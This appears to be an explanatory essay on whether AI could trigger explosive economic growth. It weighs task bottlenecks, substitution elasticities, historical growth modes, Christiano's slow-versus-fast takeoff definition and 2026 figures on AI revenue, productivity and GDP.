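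Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Anyone who predicts such growth needs strong evidence that it will continue across many orders of magnitude. The failure of the 1960 population forecast shows how abruptly rapid growth can end.

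This is a strong argument against treating the curve's final weeks as a forecast. It is much weaker against explosive economic growth, which requires a tenfold rise in the growth rate, not infinite growth. The world's growth rate has risen tenfold before, from about 0.3% a year in 1400 to 3% shortly after 1900. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. The semiconductor example supports both sides, because research productivity fell but a large enough increase in research effort offset the fall for decades.

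### Tasks that hold back the rest

Another objection is that even if AI becomes extremely good at many tasks, the remaining ones will limit output. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth can stay moderate even when machines do nearly everything, because spending shifts towards whatever is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors available as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. A person must still decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can then invert it almost instantly.

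Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

In this formula, *s* is the automated tasks' share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and it is below 1 when every task is essential. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If *σ* is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in half of all paid work would raise output by 18%.

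Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from a similar model, partly because they let the workers and machines no longer needed for automated tasks move to the remaining ones. This changes the power in the formula from *σ*/(1 − *σ*) to 1/(1 − *σ*):

| Share automated | *σ* | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
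| One third | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Workers would surely move to some extent, so the static estimates in the third column are too low for a change that takes decades. Even the larger gains need not mean explosive growth. A 100-fold rise in output takes about 17.5 years at 30% a year, but spread over 80 years it requires average growth of only 6%.

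The right value of *σ* is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, whereas Jones and Tonetti's lower figure measures how easily one task replaces another. The two measures differ because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, so the higher estimates don't refute the lower one.

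Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. They simulate two versions of the future:

- If machines improve at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

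These simulations rest on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. From the answers, they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The general result of a slow acceleration may be sound, but the simulated dates are sensitive to errors in ChatGPT's estimates.

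Erdil and Besiroglu agree that the effect of automation would come late. If machines took over an equal share of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and very fast towards the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's essay as a reason to expect little extra growth for at least a decade or two. That forecast could be correct even if explosive growth comes later, because the objection is mainly about timing unless some tasks can never be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work.

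A slow start also limits what current data can rule out. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs that growth was about to explode and did not find them. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but not beyond. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths to explosion and near-stagnation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so a test like Nordhaus's could not tell them apart today.

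### Knife edges and pizzerias

More generally, Hammond complains that these forecasts follow trivially from their assumptions. In the simplest model of growth through investment, output grows at a steady rate only if *β* is exactly 1. If *β* is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond argues that this sensitivity makes it a toy model.

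Erdil and Besiroglu's result holds for any *β* above 0.68, which leaves a wide margin if full automation brings *β* close to 1. Davidson, however, cites a proof that a broad class of growth models produces constant exponential growth only when some parameter has a precise value. In these models, a forecast that growth will stay at 2% for another century therefore also depends on a precise value.

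Hammond argues more convincingly that rapid improvement in one business need not become rapid growth across the economy. A pizzeria might invest its profits in better methods and produce ever more pizza, until customers tire of it and switch to hamburgers. Ideas about pizza may not help much with hamburgers. In a model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research effort so thinly that growth stays steady. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible, since it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population and implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite.

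Hammond also doubts that people could consume so much. A rich collector can own hundreds of cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising average living standards to those of a country's richest residents would already increase output by orders of magnitude. This shows that there is room for a great deal of growth, but not that people would want to increase their consumption by 30% a year. Hammond expects AI to cause a temporary, possibly dramatic speed-up, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

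### Regulation, land and energy

Governments could also keep AI from replacing workers, for example by restricting large training runs or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the potential gains are enormous and cheaper computing would make the rules harder to enforce. They compare AI to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines, blueprints and people abroad until the government repealed the bans in the 1840s.

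Different motives weaken the comparison. England wanted to profit from its machines and keep rivals from doing so, and no country involved was trying to stop their use altogether. Governments that feared AI itself would share a reason to restrict it, though each would still be tempted to let others make the sacrifices.

Physical limits leave more room for growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could grow 67-fold before habitable land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Limits like these will eventually end explosive growth, but they don't seem tight enough to prevent it from starting.

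An unforeseen bottleneck is harder to exclude. Erdil and Besiroglu reason that growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era and met one major bottleneck, when population stopped responding to output. Applying a version of Laplace's rule, they get a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower probability after considering land, energy and capital individually. The 40% figure deserves little weight because it is based on a single past bottleneck, but it is one of the few estimates here that uses the long historical record.

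### When automated research is enough

AI may automate research on AI long before it can do everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that would be enough to make growth explosive. In the model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

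Suppose, as a simplified example, that a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 7% improvement by making research more productive, and to another 4% by raising the income that pays for research. With only one of these effects, each improvement would be smaller than the last, but together they make a 10% improvement lead to a further 11%, so progress accelerates.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti's fastest case takes about 40 years, partly because they use a single process of automation for research and all other work, so research can't be automated faster than the rest. Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, but the two sides disagree about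 whether it will.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists people, computing power and data as places where the loop could break, and notes that higher output could pay for more computing power and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which more computing power can always make up for less able AI. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power, since running more copies would not help with tasks that none of them can do.

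Better software might matter less to the wider economy than automated factories. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth because machines could build more machines, whereas automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a similar ranking, but for AI progress rather than economic growth. It estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone.

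### The odds and the role of history

In 2021 Davidson estimated that the probability of explosive growth this century was more than 10%. He multiplied the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time, which he put at more than 30%, by the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth, which he put at more than a third. Someone who now thinks such AI is 80% likely this century would get more than 25% from the same calculation.

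Economists surveyed about long-run growth were far more sceptical. All were at least 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey included growth rates only since 1900 and did not mention advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about one half if AI can do nearly all work. This is compatible with their judgment that each of nine objections is unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, because small risks accumulate. If nine independent objections each had a 7% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a nearly 50% chance that at least one did. The real objections overlap, so the combined risk is smaller than in this example, but it is still substantial.

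In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A forecaster can therefore accept that AI would restart the loop and still expect full automation to take more than a decade.

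The historical series contributes little to any of these estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu take the returns to research from modern American data and the cost of a machine worker from chip prices, so their calculation would hardly change if every output figure from before 1900 were worthless. The older record can still be used to answer the objection that 30% growth is too far outside past experience, because 3% growth was once just as unprecedented. It also supports Davidson's "ignorance story", which holds that people who can't explain past accelerations shouldn't rule out another.

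Hanson's forecasts of how fast an economy with machine intelligence would grow depend heavily on his method. In a 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, he used conservative assumptions and found that growth would rise from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, about 40% a year at the time. At that rate the economy would double about every two years, compared with the two weeks he had inferred from past growth modes.

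## How a new growth mode would first show itself

Economic models do not settle when or by how much AI might speed up growth, so it helps to know what the early stages would look like. If growth comes in separate modes, the next one should be detectable before it changes world output. Hanson suggested in his paper on growth modes that a new mode may exist on a small scale long beforehand, as a part of the economy that already grows at about the rate the whole economy will later reach.

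### A small sector that already grows fast

Suppose that one sector doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is the weighted average of the two:

growth of total output = 3% + (sector's share × 97%)

| Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year | Years since the share was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 12.7% | 7.1 |
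| 50% | 51.5% | 10.4 |

For the first three and a half years, the sector adds less than one percentage point to growth, so those years are hard to tell apart from ordinary good ones. About seven years later, the sector makes up half of the economy.

Hanson looked for a sector like this inside the early industrial economy. Scientific journals and societies doubled roughly every 30 years in the century before 1750, and the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. World output took around a century to double in 1750. If Hanson's sum of four modes is projected backwards, the industrial mode would have supplied only about 0.3% of world output in 1750, and it became the largest mode only in 1903.

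Hanson rightly treats the match as a weak hint. He already knew which growth rate he was looking for, and other counts he considered doubled every 10 years (American engineers) or every 20 (important discoveries). The number of journals can also grow without making anyone richer. An observer in 1750 would have had little reason to single out journals from everything else that was growing quickly.

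A faster growth mode would give less warning. At Hanson's forecast doubling time of 2.3 weeks, a sector that simply adds to the old economy would go from a millionth of output to half of it in 46 weeks. Hanson also illustrates a more gradual case, in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before (for example, 5.3% instead of 5%). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had from 2 million BC to 2040.

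### Substitutes and complements

If the new kind of output can't replace the old, the bottlenecks described earlier slow the change in total growth.

In the formula that Hanson used to join two modes, *x* is the contribution of the old mode, *y* is that of the new one, and the power *a* is higher when they are closer substitutes. If both sell at competitive prices, the new mode's weight *w* is also its share of spending, and:

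*w* / (1 − *w*) = (*y*/*x*)ᵃ

Suppose that *y* doubles every year relative to *x*. The time the new mode needs to go from 1% of spending to 50% then depends only on *a*:

| Power *a* | Where the value comes from | Time from 1% to 50% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Farming, in Hanson's preferred model | 2.8 years |
| 1 | A plain sum of the two modes | 6.6 years |
| 0.5 | For comparison | 13 years |
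| 0.094 | Industry, in the same model | 71 years |

If the power is below 1, the new mode's prices fall as its output grows, so its revenue would understate how fast that output is growing.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Christiano proposed a test that uses only total output. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports that he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extremely disruptive.

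AI Impacts checked whether past growth followed the same rule and found two apparent exceptions, both in the early millennia of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period. The Industrial Revolution followed the rule. The farming precedent therefore suggests a fast takeoff and the industrial one a slow takeoff, but the farming evidence relies on the kind of ancient figures that Garfinkel found unreliable.

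In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano sketched how AI might still produce a fairly sharp change. In his scenario, an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it reaches 10% of output, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. The five-point figure fits a doubling time close to two years, since a sector of that size that doubled every year would add nearly ten points. Christiano thought this was still unlikely to count as a fast takeoff. His conclusion fits the arithmetic, because total output can't double within a year if its fastest-growing part takes at least a year to double.

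The boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff lies roughly where AI output triples each year. Responding to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano considers a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplied the rest. This takeoff just qualifies as slow because world output doubled over four years before it first doubled within one.

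If AI output grew 12-fold a year, world output would double in a year that began with AI at only about a tenth of human output. AI would have added little to the total in the four years before.

Christiano's probability for a fast takeoff rose from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of the increase in cases near the boundary between fast and slow. He expects several things to slow takeoff, above all that AI still needs people for much of its work. Computers and large experiments are also harder to multiply quickly than AI workers, and investment can't keep rising at its recent pace. But AI systems might work mainly on AI research, which could speed up AI progress while AI is still a small part of the economy.

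He thinks the biggest question is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. With only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

### AI revenue in 2026

AI companies' revenue has reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. On average, it doubled every 3.3 months. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a pace at which revenue doubles every 5.4 months. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year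 earlier.

Nvidia's growth matches the faster end of Christiano's sketch, and Anthropic's is near the slow end of Hanson's 2016 forecast of a doubling every few weeks to few months. Both companies are still small beside the world economy, which Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts at $128 trillion for 2026, based on forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table multiplies each company's quarterly revenue by four and treats world output as fixed:

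| Company | Revenue per year | Doublings to 10% of world output | Doublings to all of world output | Time to 10% at the past year's pace | Time to 10% at the latest quarter's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 7.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 years | 4.6 years |

Todd's July figure of $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together would have to double 10.3 times to equal world output. Adjusting world output for what money buys in each country raises it to about $223 trillion (IMF, *World Economic Outlook*, 2026), which adds only 0.8 doublings.

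These distances are not forecasts. A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, so the growth of the whole sector is a better test than Anthropic's alone.

### Why revenue is not value added

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the sum of the value added by all producers, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses to make its products. An AI company that sells $10 billion of services and rents $6 billion of computing has at most $4 billion of value added.

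The gap could be large for Anthropic, whose operating expenses of $17.5 billion exceeded its revenue after computing costs surged. It is probably smaller for Nvidia, which keeps 74.8% of its revenue, or about $87 billion a quarter, after the direct cost of its products. Adding the revenues of AI developers and chipmakers would also count some money twice, because part of developers' computing spending pays for chips.

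AI revenue can understate or overstate AI's effect on total output. If a law firm uses a cheap AI system to handle twice as many cases, most of the gain appears in the law firm's output rather than in AI revenue. If a company instead pays an AI developer for work that its employees used to do, AI revenue rises, but total output rises only if those employees then produce something else.

### What the totals show so far

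Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes part of the American economy's recent strength to investment in AI. The 4.3% is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. It was nearly twice the previous quarter's rate, but quarterly growth varies widely. It fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth, and it was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2023, according to Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026).

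Much of the AI spending was on building. The journalist Michael Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first official estimate for the quarter. Imported chips are subtracted from GDP, which offset some of this investment's contribution to growth, and home building shrank as data centres crowded it out.

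Output per hour worked is a better sign that AI is changing how people produce things. It rose 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and at that pace it would double in about 33 years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

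According to the Associated Press, the IMF expects world economic growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, and its economists say the AI boom is offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. The slowdown is little evidence against a new growth mode, because a sector that makes up 0.1% of world output would add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth even if it were doubling every year. Chips are already nearly a large enough sector that their effect should show in world growth. Nvidia's revenue rose by about $235 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of world output, though its value added rose by less.

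### A new mode or an ordinary boom

The main weakness of the early-sector test, as Hanson acknowledges, is that nearly all sectors that grow this fast later slow down. Suppose the AI sector doubles every year until it makes up 5% of output, then grows no faster than the rest of the economy. Total growth would reach about 5.6% in the last year of doubling, then return to 3%. Until the sector slowed, the test could not distinguish its boom from the start of a new mode.

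Christiano and another participant in the 2020 discussion disagreed about how common this pattern is. The other participant thought that most industries grow quickly, reach a plateau and often decline. Christiano replied that productivity in fields such as semiconductors, batteries and farming improves fairly steadily for decades, and that a plateau is more typical of adoption, which has a limit. AI revenue reflects both adoption and productivity, so growth from new customers must end once everyone who wants AI has it, but growth from better and cheaper systems could continue.

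Several observations would help to separate the two cases:

| What to watch | If AI is a new mode | If AI is an ordinary boom | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of world value added | Keeps rising fast beyond 1% and then 10% | Levels off at a few percent | Anthropic's growth is slowing; Nvidia's is steady |
| Money for expansion | Comes mostly from AI's own earnings | Depends on investors and lenders | Anthropic has an operating loss and large spending commitments |
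| Computing, power and machines | AI helps to produce more of them, so they get cheaper | They stay scarce as AI companies compete for them | Anthropic pays extra for short-term computing |
| Productivity | Rises faster each year in many industries | Rises briefly or in a few industries | Up 2.1% in a year in the United States |
| World growth | Climbs for several years running | Returns to about 3% | 3.1%, down from 3.5% |

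The second row matters because a sector that relies on outside money can't outgrow the economy that supplies it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Young companies often spend ahead of their income, so this is compatible with either case for now.

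A fall in AI investment would be especially informative, because building data centres raises GDP during construction whether or not they are put to good use later. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects investment to slow and American growth to weaken in 2027, and the IMF's forecast also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. If productivity keeps accelerating after investment slows, an ordinary boom becomes a much less plausible explanation. If productivity growth fades too, AI will look more like the many fast-growing sectors that levelled off.

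All these signs could come too late if AI becomes very capable before businesses adopt it widely, as Yudkowsky expects. Davidson's later work for Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because this measure doesn't depend on adoption, it could reveal a fast takeoff while GDP still looked normal, but someone would have to judge what AI could do in jobs where nobody had yet used it.
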